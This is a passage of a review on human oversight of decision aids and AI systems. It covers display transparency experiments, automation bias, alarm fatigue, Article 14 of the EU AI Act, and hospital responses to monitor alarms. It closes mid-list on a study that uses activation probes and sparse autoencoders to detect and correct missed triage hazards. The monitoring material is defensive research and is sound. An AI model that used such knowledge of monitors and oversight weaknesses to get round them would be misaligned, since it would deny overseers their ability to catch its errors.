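Each vehicle has a score for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The mission sets the weights for these scores, such as 80%, 10% and 10%, and hazards such as rain change some of the scores. A decision aid, the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or chooses Plan B, then learns which was right.

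The basic display shows how the aid weighted the three scores. The fullest display also shows which vehicle the aid rated better on each score and how it calculated the numbers. If the aid omits rain that should raise a fuel score from 30 to 40, the graph shows 30 and no rain symbol, so a participant can find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

Mercado and colleagues had earlier used a similar task with a choice between two plans. Bhaskara reports that adding the reasons for the proposal increased correct acceptance by 11%, to 87%. Adding statements of uncertainty, such as doubt about how fog would affect speed, brought it to 89%, which was not reliably different. Participants in a study by Stowers and colleagues accepted correct advice most often when the display included predictions and uncertainty as well as reasons, but the study's 2016 report gave no statistical test of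 that difference. They also rated the system as less usable once it displayed uncertainty, while Mercado's participants rated theirs as more usable with reasons and uncertainty.

Three later papers from the Australian group compared a fuller display with a simpler one and reported acceptance of right and wrong advice separately:

- Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared a display of the aid's final scores with one that also showed the calculation.
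- Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared the basic display with the fullest one.
- Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, made the same comparison in two experiments, and also let participants choose between the displays.

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

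| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was right | Right advice accepted, simpler → fuller display | Effect size for acceptance | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% → 94% | about 0.7 | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | 75% | 86% → 91% | 0.6 to 0.7 | 72% → 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 73 | 80% | 88% → 92% | 0.43 | No clear change |
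| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | 88 | 80% | Increased | 0.46 | No clear change |

In the 2023 experiment, an acceptance counted only if the participant also correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate. The experiment's effect size is calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations. Inaccurate information also counts as a fault in its reliability figures.

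The fuller display often saved time. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0 in the 2023 experiment and 10.7 instead of 11.7 in the 2024 one, and participants reported slightly less workload in both. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its use of symbols and graphs, since other experiments had mostly added text.

### Why wrong advice still got through

The fuller display helped people accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. Signal detection theory explains how this can happen. Write *H* for the share of right advice that people accept and *F* for the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

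*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that people distinguish right from wrong advice better. A lower *c* means that they agree more readily with any advice.

In the 2024 experiment, *H* was 86% and *F* was 28% with the basic display, which gives a *d*′ of 1.66 and a *c* of −0.25. With the fullest display, *H* was 91% and *F* was 27%, so *d*′ rose to 1.95 and *c* fell to −0.36. (The published values differ slightly because they are averages of values calculated for each person.) If *c* had stayed at −0.25, the better discrimination would have raised the rejection of wrong advice from 72% to about 77%. It rose only to 73% because participants also became readier to agree.

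Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results of six experiments with this task and found the same pattern. With the fullest display, participants accepted right advice more often, discriminated better, decided faster and had more trust, but they did not reject wrong advice more often.

The consequences depend on how often the advice is wrong. At the hospital with 2,000 cases and 20 harmful errors a day, the rates from the 2024 experiment imply that the fuller display would reduce the number of times staff overrule sound advice from about 277 to 178 a day. Staff would still accept between 5 and 6 of the 20 harmful errors with either display, so the hospital could not count on the fuller display to catch the system's mistakes.

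The true number of accepted errors might well be higher, because people may check less when advice is usually right. In the 2023 experiment, participants with the fullest display rejected 76% of wrong advice when the aid was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. Participants with the simpler display rejected 67% at 90% reliability. The fuller display did solve the opposite problem of rejecting right advice. When the aid was 65% reliable, participants with the simpler display rejected more right advice, but participants with the fuller display did not. The evidence on wrong advice is weaker, because it comes from a planned comparison within one group and the overall test for an interaction was not significant.

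Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, directly measured how much participants checked advice with a calculator when each use cost them money. With greater transparency, participants used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. When the penalty for a mistake was higher, they checked more and rejected more wrong advice.

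Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, because transparency also removed the extra time people otherwise spent on high-stakes decisions. That is reasonable if the display already shows what a check would reveal. In a hospital, however, the display may repeat an error in its source data. If staff entered the wrong weight in a patient's record, even a clear display of the dose calculation will show that wrong weight, and only a check against the patient will reveal the error.

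### Confidence figures

A confidence figure shows how likely the advice is to be right, but not why. Mercado's statements about fog describe doubt about one input, so the operator still has to work out what that doubt means for the advice.

In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Across all missions, people with the labels did no better than people without them, whichever display they used.

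Participants did respond to the labels. The table combines both displays.

| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Overall accuracy | Accuracy if they had always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident (60%) | 87% | 74% | 82% | 60% |
| Highly confident (90%) | 91% | 64% | 88% | 90% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two and the stated reliability. When the aid was highly confident, people would have been slightly more accurate if they had always accepted its advice. Checking the advice themselves when the aid was somewhat confident made them about 22 percentage points more accurate than always accepting it would have.

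Even at 60%, the advice was more likely right than wrong, so the label alone never gave people a reason to choose Plan B. It could help only by leading them to look more carefully at the doubtful missions. They took longer over those missions, but they mostly became less willing to agree with the advice and were not reliably better at telling when it was right.

Other evidence on confidence is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had to deal with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, but many of those who saw current confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people used an aid to judge whether there were more blue or orange dots. Showing the aid's certainty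 as a percentage or another graded measure did not improve their use of it.

These experiments used genuine confidence levels. If a hospital displayed poorly calibrated scores, such as those from the earlier medical probe, as percentages, it would mislead operators about when to check.

### Information without a recommendation

One way to prevent people from agreeing too readily is to give them the information without a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. One group saw no extra information, another saw the aid's final scores, and the third also saw how the aid had calculated them. Each participant completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one.

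Participants chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. They correctly judged whether the extra information was accurate 93% of the time with a recommendation and 94% without. This difference suggests that they examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

The extra information significantly improved the choice of vehicle when a recommendation accompanied it (effect size 0.50), but not without one. The benefit did not differ significantly between the two conditions, though, so the apparent difference may be due to chance. The experiment gives no support for removing recommendations, but it doesn't prove that information needs a recommendation to be useful.

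It also gives a reason to avoid partial explanations. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores and 15.7 seconds when the display also showed the calculation. People who saw only the final scores may have had to reconstruct the calculation themselves. People who also saw the calculation reported less workload and more trust than this group did.

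### Information on request

If extra information is useful only for some decisions, the display could hide it until the operator asks for it. Tatasciore and colleagues expected this to help people reject wrong advice, reasoning that people read information more carefully when they choose to see it.

In the first experiment, participants looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose the basic or the fullest display. In the second, they saw the basic display first and could press a button at any time to add the rest. Participants chose the fullest display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen.

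Participants chose the fullest display mainly for hard missions. On a 10-point scale, the average difficulty rating was 5.5 for missions on which they chose it and 3.9 for the others. A higher penalty for mistakes made no significant difference. Habits also varied widely. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for the extra information, and 12 asked for it every time.

Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than they were with either fixed display. In the first experiment it also increased reported workload, perhaps because choosing takes effort. A mission can look easy because the aid has overlooked something, so operators who ask for information only on hard missions may not ask when they need it. The same could happen in triage if a missing test result makes a patient's record look reassuring.

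It is unclear from the experiments whether people asked for information too rarely, because those who asked often may have differed from those who did not. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who could request the fuller display did so on 68% of trials, and decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and about as accurately. Providing information on request may therefore be a good alternative to making operators step through a series of screens, even if it is no better than a well-designed permanent display.

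The order in which people see information may also matter. In the first 2025 experiment, the fullest display did not help participants tell right advice from wrong, unlike in the group's earlier work. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the six-second preview may have weakened the display's benefit, since participants had already studied the hazards and weights. The experiment also mixed the two displays from one mission to the next, which may have prevented participants from developing a routine. When the researchers removed the preview and separated the displays into blocks, the results came closer to the earlier ones. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear which was responsible.

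### Whether there is a best middle level

Some experiments suggest that a moderate amount of information works best. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had participants supervise a convoy of three vehicles. A software agent sometimes proposed a different route, and participants accepted or rejected it while also watching for threats. Bhaskara gives examples of the three types of message:

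- "Change to convoy path recommended."
- The same message with a reason, "Activity in area: Dense Fog."
- The same message and reason with "Time of Report: 1 [h]."

In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not the alternative. Giving the reason reduced complacency, in that people accepted fewer wrong proposals. Adding the age of the report increased complacency again and lowered performance. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reason then had little effect overall, and differences between individuals mattered more. The age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, with lower performance and quicker decisions.

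This result does not establish that a middle level of information is best, because the longest message differed from the middle one by a single item. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has cleared or that it has spread, and Wright and colleagues attribute the result to this ambiguity. A clear extra item might have helped, and in the vehicle-selection task the fullest display was usually the best. The experiments therefore support removing or explaining ambiguous items, but they do not identify an ideal amount of information.

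The finding is relevant to medical displays, which often show the time of a test. In the earlier sepsis example, the model used a lactate result that was eight hours old. If the display showed "06:10" next to the result, the nurse would have to decide what that meant for the score. With the message "This result is from before the pulse rose. Repeat the test", the nurse would know what to do. No experiment described here has compared such wordings.

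### Explanations of AI advice

Experiments with machine-learning models also suggest caution. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. People who could see the model's weights were better at predicting its output when it used only a few inputs. But seeing the weights made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

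Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Teams with explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the system's confidence. The vehicle experiments showed a similar pattern, although the fuller display did improve discrimination there.

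A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference.

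The 2025 experiment on recommendations fits this pattern. Participants were right on 85% of missions without a recommendation, the aid was right on 82.5%, and participants with the aid were right on 89%. A hospital should not expect the same gain from a system that is already more accurate than its staff. If a display makes staff more willing to overrule such a system, they could catch a few more of its errors but reject enough correct recommendations to lower overall accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

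### A display for one triage case

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden back pain after fainting at home. The triage system recommends that a doctor see him within 10 minutes, because these signs together can mean that his main artery is leaking. The ambulance crew measured a normal blood pressure 50 minutes ago, and nobody has measured it since.

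| Information | Who sees it and when | Evidence for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent: doctor within 10 minutes" | Nurse, at once | A recommendation raised accuracy from 85% to 89% in one vehicle experiment |
| "Sudden back pain and fainting", next to the recommendation | Nurse, at once | Reasons helped people accept right advice, but usually not reject wrong advice |
| "Blood pressure is 50 minutes old. Measure it now. If it is low, he needs a doctor immediately." | Nurse, at once | Indirect: an unexplained report time encouraged complacency in the convoy experiments |
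| Confidence in the recommendation, if calibrated | Nurse, on request | Accurate labels gave no overall benefit in one vehicle experiment |
| All inputs with their times, how each affected the advice, and the guideline | Nurse, on request | Choosing the display gave the same accuracy as a fixed display |
| Novelty and probe scores, model version, drift charts and monitor history | Maintainer only | No direct test; the choice rests on the different tasks of nurse and maintainer |

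The instruction to measure the blood pressure has to appear immediately. Participants in the 2025 experiments left the extra information closed on more than half of the missions, so a hospital should not make the operator press a button to see anything that could change the decision. A new measurement can also show that the patient's blood pressure has fallen since the ambulance crew measured it, which a longer explanation of the recommendation could not.

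Keeping the confidence figure off the first screen is a judgement call. Seeing "highly confident" made people in the 2024 experiment less likely to reject wrong advice, and a missed emergency can be fatal. A hospital could instead show confidence only when it is low, as a prompt to check. These experiments did not test that design, and nurses might come to treat the absence of a warning as a guarantee.

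None of these experiments gave operators the output of a separate monitor, such as a Mahalanobis distance or a probe score. A nurse could do little with "novelty: 40". If the score is high enough for the system to abstain, the screen can instead read "No advice: this case is unlike those the system was trained on. Assess the patient without it." The maintainer receives the score with the rest of the case record.

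Before using the display, the hospital should test it against a simpler one with its own nurses, on cases that include wrong advice. It should report acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide the problem that the vehicle experiments revealed. The hospital needs about 290 decisions on wrong advice with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in rejection from 70% to 80%. If one test case in five contains wrong advice, it needs about 1,450 decisions in total per display, and more if each nurse contributes many of them. Nurses who see wrong advice that often will probably check more carefully than on the ward, so the test may overestimate how many errors they would catch in daily use.

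## How operators respond to alarms

In most of the display experiments, people judged every recommendation they received. A nurse on a ward has other work, so an alarm has to interrupt her, and when none sounds she may not look at the screen at all. She can rely on the system too much or too little:

| What the system does | What the operator does | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong advice | Follows it | Over-reliance (error of commission) |
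| Stays silent about a real problem | Does not check | Over-reliance (error of omission) |
| Raises a true alarm | Dismisses it or responds late | Under-reliance |

Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed problems but increases false alarms, and staff may then start to dismiss true alarms.

### Complacency and automation bias

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias. The complacency research examined operators who checked automatic equipment too rarely to notice when it failed, while the automation bias research examined people who followed a decision aid's wrong advice, or did nothing because the aid gave no warning.

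Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias mainly by attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a nurse with five patients to medicate may stop checking a monitor that has been right all week. With automation bias, she may look at evidence that contradicts the monitor but give it too little weight. Both problems occurred in experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

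In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They study the first failure after a long run of correct operation, when operators have had no recent reason to doubt the system. Operators can question incorrect advice, but to catch missing advice they have to look for a problem that nothing on the screen suggests.

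Wrong advice can also lead people to abandon a correct judgement. In a study of computer-aided diagnosis by Charles Friedman and colleagues, clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the system's wrong one in 6% of cases.

However, it is sometimes reasonable for staff not to check a system when its monitor raises no alarm. At the hospital with 2,000 cases and 20 harmful errors a day, the monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate raises no alarm on 1,883 cases, 2 of which contain an error. Staff who checked a random 10% of these would review 188 cases a day and find one error every five days on average. A critic who called them complacent for skipping these checks would have to show that checking was a better use of their time than other work.

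### Loss of awareness and skill

People who only supervise an automated system can lose track of the situation. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the whole decision to the system were less aware of the situation and took longer to decide without it than those who had kept part of the decision. A decision-support system formally leaves the decision to the operator, but a nurse who acts only when an alarm sounds is close to only supervising.

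Operators' skills can also decline after a system is introduced. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that switches off a faulty system can't assume that its staff will perform as well as they did before they had it.

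### The 70% finding

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon examined how often an aid has to be right before it helps. They pooled experiments that compared people with an imperfect aid to people with none, and related the benefit to the aid's reliability, meaning its overall share of correct responses:

reliability = (true alarms + correct silences) ÷ all cases.

The benefit of having an aid disappeared when its reliability fell to about 70%. Below that, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. The review's abstract gives the number of studies as 20, while Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, count 16 that met the selection criteria. In all of these, people could see the raw data the aid used, and they knew from training or instructions that it made mistakes.

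Wickens and Dixon found that an aid's reliability mattered more when workload was high. This suggests that busy people keep using a poor aid to save effort for their other tasks, even though they could in principle ignore it and do no worse than they did without it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was considering whether to show a conflict-warning tool to more air traffic controllers. From 12 studies, they estimated the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. An aid that is right half the time might therefore help or do harm. The studies support the general finding that more reliable aids help more, but they give little support for the exact figure of 70%.

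People don't always make good use of a reliable aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a *d*′ of 3, which means it is right about 93% of the time if cases with and without a signal are equally common and it favours neither answer. They made so little use of it that their performance came close to what the least efficient models of combining two judgements predict. Pairs of people combined their judgements much better.

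### Why reliability and precision differ

The 70% figure refers to a monitor's reliability, meaning its accuracy across all cases, and is not a minimum for its precision. When failures are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the cases where the monitor correctly raises no alarm. The table gives the figures for the hospital with 20 errors among 2,000 cases. The monitors that raise alarms have a sensitivity of 90%.

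| Monitor | Reliability | Reliability without correct silences | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false-positive rate | 95.0% | 15% | 15% |
| 1% false-positive rate | 98.9% | 45% | 48% |
| Never raises an alarm | 99.0% | 0% | Undefined |

All three monitors pass a 70% test of reliability, including the useless one. If we leave out the correct silences, all three fail it.

Rein and colleagues encountered the same problem with the FAA's tool, which predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Most pairs of aircraft are never near each other, and an analyst can count these pairs as correct silences or leave them out. The tool's reliability was above the 39–72% interval when a large set of these pairs was included and below it when none were. Rein and colleagues conclude that a correct silence should count only if it gives the controller useful information.

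An aid's reliability and precision can be equal in an experiment but differ widely in a hospital where failures are rare. Suppose an aid has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%. If half of the cases in an experiment are failures, its reliability and precision are both 70%. At the hospital its reliability would still be 70%, but it would raise 14 true alarms and 594 false ones a day, for a precision of 2%.

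Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between precision and benefit, so the pooled experiments don't establish a minimum precision for an aid to be useful. But 12 studies are too few to show that precision is unimportant. Unlike the aids in these experiments, a monitor that reads activations uses information the operator cannot see, so it may be worth having even at a lower accuracy. It will help only if operators still respond to its alarms when most of them are false.

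### Alert fatigue and override rates

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. Intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. These figures describe clinical alarms in general, not AI monitors. Conklin and colleagues describe how staff learn that certain alarms are almost always harmless and begin to close or ignore them. They call this inference rational given the history of false alarms, but catastrophic when an alarm is real. They also cite evidence that repeated false alarms slow the response to real events.

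A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, meaning that they dismissed the alert and continued with the prescription. In a 2014 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode about half of the alerts on outpatient prescriptions, and reviewers judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

An override rate alone is a poor measure of under-reliance. Suppose that 10 of 100 alerts are true. A clinician who recognises every false alert overrides 90 and accepts the 10 true ones, while a clinician who overrides 90 at random dismisses about 9 of the true ones. Both have an override rate of 90%, so reviewers can only tell them apart by examining individual cases.

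Maintainers also report alert fatigue. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work on machine-learning systems in 11 countries. Respondents said that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue, and that alert thresholds were hard to set. Some still monitored by hand because automated tools were too complex or did not suit their field. The researchers recruited largely through LinkedIn, and only 12% of respondents mentioned experience in health care, so the survey cannot show how common alert fatigue is among hospital maintainers.

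### Graded alarms, grouping and limits on interruptions

A graded alarm system interrupts people only for serious problems and presents the rest less forcefully. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information on drug interactions. One sorted its alerts into three levels of severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's system did not let clinicians override those alerts. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

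Blocking an action can do harm. In a 2010 trial, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that increases its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. A block is therefore a poor choice for any monitor whose alarms are often wrong.

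Grouping combines several alarms about one problem into a single message. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same patient visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. This supports grouping only indirectly, because visits with many reminders may also involve sicker patients and busier clinicians. Grouping can also hide a change. If a patient's risk rises from 31% to 70%, the system should send a new message rather than just add a line to the old one.

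Conklin and colleagues propose limiting interruptions according to how busy the operator is. Their design is for a submarine technician who also watches for cyberattacks. Software would estimate the technician's workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. It would raise the threshold for low-value alerts when the workload is high and lower it when outside communications are active, because these create a route for an attack.

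The system could hide alerts just when the operator is too busy to notice anything else. Conklin and colleagues would therefore store every alert the system handled alone and regularly send some to a person for review. They have not tested whether the workload estimate predicts how well people review alerts. A hospital could estimate workload from the number of patients per nurse, but it would need to test that measure too.

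### Oversight as a job

An alarm also fails if the person who receives it cannot act on it. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as deliberate work that an organisation must choose and train people to do. They divide it into monitoring and intervention and list what each requires. The questions in the table apply their list to a sepsis alarm on a night shift.

| Part of the job | Requirement | Question |
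|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Information is available | Does the alarm arrive in time, with the age of the test results? |
| Monitoring | The person detects it | Can the nurse notice it among the other alarms? |
| Monitoring | The person interprets it | Does she know what a 34% risk calls for? |
| Intervention | The person is able to act | May she order a blood test, or must she find a doctor? |
| Intervention | Action is feasible | Can anyone take and analyse the sample now? |

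A better display helps mainly with the monitoring questions. A clearer alarm will not speed up treatment if a nurse has to wait two hours for a doctor. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on four kinds of work. In hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

Checking everything is rarely practical. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades or on areas where the system was likely to be weak.

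The researchers identified four needs from the discussions: a clear role, insight into how the system decides, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and the AI. They used an existing model of what makes work satisfying to develop these into 12 design considerations. The workshops show what people wanted after a short trial, which may differ from what helps them over months.

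A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive, disagreed about what the assistant should do, and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

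In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes, with mixed results:

- Tutors could filter conversations by features such as length. Seven of the eight valued being able to choose what to review, though they still found the task repetitive.
- They could share conversations with one another. Some described a stronger sense of community, yet all but one rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, or less so.
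- The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments. Tutors then saw more purpose in the work, but remained unsure whether any particular comment had an effect.

Mastery ratings, which cover how well tutors understood the task and their own performance, rose for seven of the eight tutors. The study had no comparison group and the changes were all made at once, so it cannot show which change raised the ratings. It measured the tutors' experience, not how many faults they found.

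Its most useful finding for a hospital is that a better reporting interface cannot make up for a maintainer who does not respond to reports. A nurse who has reported 20 false alarms without getting a reply or seeing any change has little reason to report the next one, even if the form is easier to use.

### Article 14 and the duty to be aware

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 14(4)(b) also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency known as automation bias. Under the 2026 amendment, Article 14 applies from the same dates as the Act's logging rules.

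Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the duty to raise awareness of automation bias can work as written. One problem is that the duty falls on the provider, while automation bias occurs in the deployer's organisation and has causes there that the provider does not control. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot give a nurse more time per patient. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people but does not repeat the duty on automation bias.

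The duty is also hard to enforce, because an authority would have to prove that automation bias had occurred. Suppose nurses miss 15% of certain emergencies when they work alone and 28% when the system wrongly advises "routine". The advice accounts for a little under half of the misses in the second group, but for any single patient, nobody can tell whether the nurse would have made the same mistake without the advice. Many decisions, such as whom to hire, may not even have an agreed right answer.

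Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require only awareness of automation bias rather than regulate the risk itself. The evidence Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed supports this criticism, since people who had training or instructions still showed the bias. A warning about the bias might even give a hospital a reason to blame a nurse for a mistake that the hospital's staffing and the vendor's display made likely.

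Awareness is only one part of Article 14, though, and the general requirement of effective oversight could also justify design requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act appears to be the first EU regulation to require attention to behavioural research, and they propose that its supporting technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard could require providers to measure how often trained operators accept wrong advice, which an authority could check without proving what any one nurse was thinking.

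## Acting on an alarm and testing the monitor

An alarm is useful only if the hospital has decided beforehand what to do about it. The table lists the possible responses, from least to most disruptive.

| Response | When it suits | What the hospital needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | One doubtful case | A message that names an action |
| Withhold the advice (abstention) | One case, or all cases with the same fault | A screen that clearly shows there is no advice |
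| Pass the case to a person or a simpler rule | One case, or all cases with the same fault | Staff time, and a rule tested on local patients |
| Return to an earlier version (rollback) | A trend that began with an update | The old version, still able to read today's data |
| Stop the system | Serious errors across many cases, or with no known cause | Staff who can work without it |
| Retrain the model | A lasting change in patients or treatment | New labelled cases and a test for release |

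Software can warn or withhold advice within seconds, and doing so on a false alarm does little harm. Rolling back, stopping or retraining the model affects every patient, so a person should make those decisions using evidence from many cases. Retraining also takes the longest and produces a new model that needs testing from the start.

Leaving a faulty system on is sometimes safer than stopping it. Suppose a fault lowers a sepsis model's sensitivity from 60% to 50%, but nurses working without the model would recognise only 40% of cases. The hospital would then miss more patients by stopping the model than by leaving it on during the repair.

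A hospital should decide in advance which results trigger each response, who may order it at night, and how soon it must happen. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, calls for predefined update procedures because data, workflows, tools and models change. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework, stores each version of its rules and monitoring definitions with a change log and a way to roll back.

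A hospital that buys its model can usually withhold advice or stop the system without the vendor, but it needs the vendor to roll back or retrain the model. In the United States, a vendor can agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which lists permitted changes and the criteria for making them. Changes within the plan need no new submission. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU has no equivalent.

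### From alarm to cause: a change of units

In a hypothetical incident, a sepsis model normally issues about 100 warnings a day on 2,000 cases, or about 4 an hour. A laboratory that handles 300 of those cases starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. One mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL, so a normal value of 1.1 arrives as 9.9. The range check accepts 9.9 because a patient in severe shock can have a lactate of 9.9 mmol/L. Warnings rise to about 16 an hour, which triggers an alarm from the monitor that tracks the warning rate.

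1. The maintainer reruns stored cases and gets the old scores, so the model and its settings have not changed.
2. The maintainer compares each input with the previous week's values. Lactate has a new cluster around 10, while pulse and temperature look the same as before. A real outbreak would probably have changed those too.
3. Sorting the high values by source shows that they all come from one laboratory and all date from after 2 a.m.
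4. In one case record, the laboratory's message says "9.9 mg/dL" and the model received 9.9. The conversion code ignored the unit.
5. The laboratory confirms that it installed new software overnight.

After step 3, the maintainer knows enough to withhold the advice for that laboratory's patients. Staff can use NEWS2 for them, since it relies on vital signs, not lactate, and can keep using the sepsis model for the other patients. Rolling back the model would not help, because the old version also expects mmol/L. Retraining on the new data could do harm, because the model might learn that a lactate of 9.9 is often harmless and later miss patients in shock.

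The maintainer changes the software to convert each result according to its stated unit and reject any result without one. The maintainer then rescores the affected cases and tells clinicians which warnings were wrong, since some patients may be receiving antibiotics they do not need.

The opposite change, from mg/dL to mmol/L, would be harder to notice. A model built for mg/dL would read a dangerous lactate of 4 mmol/L as 4 mg/dL, which is lower than most healthy values. Warnings might fall from 100 a day to 85, which would barely show in an hourly count.

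### Detecting an error and correcting it

In the lactate incident, the maintainer could repair the input. When a language model makes an error on a correct input, software could in principle detect the error in the model's activations and edit them to correct the answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of doing this in triage.

The study used 400 short case descriptions. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, and 12 of those contained a hazard. Three physicians judged each case. Two language models then gave advice in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a listed phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

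Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers tried to use such internal information to correct the missed hazards:

- Concept steering applies to Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard.
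- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, ideally with one meaning each. In Qwen, 3,695 features were associated with hazards. The researchers set the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards.
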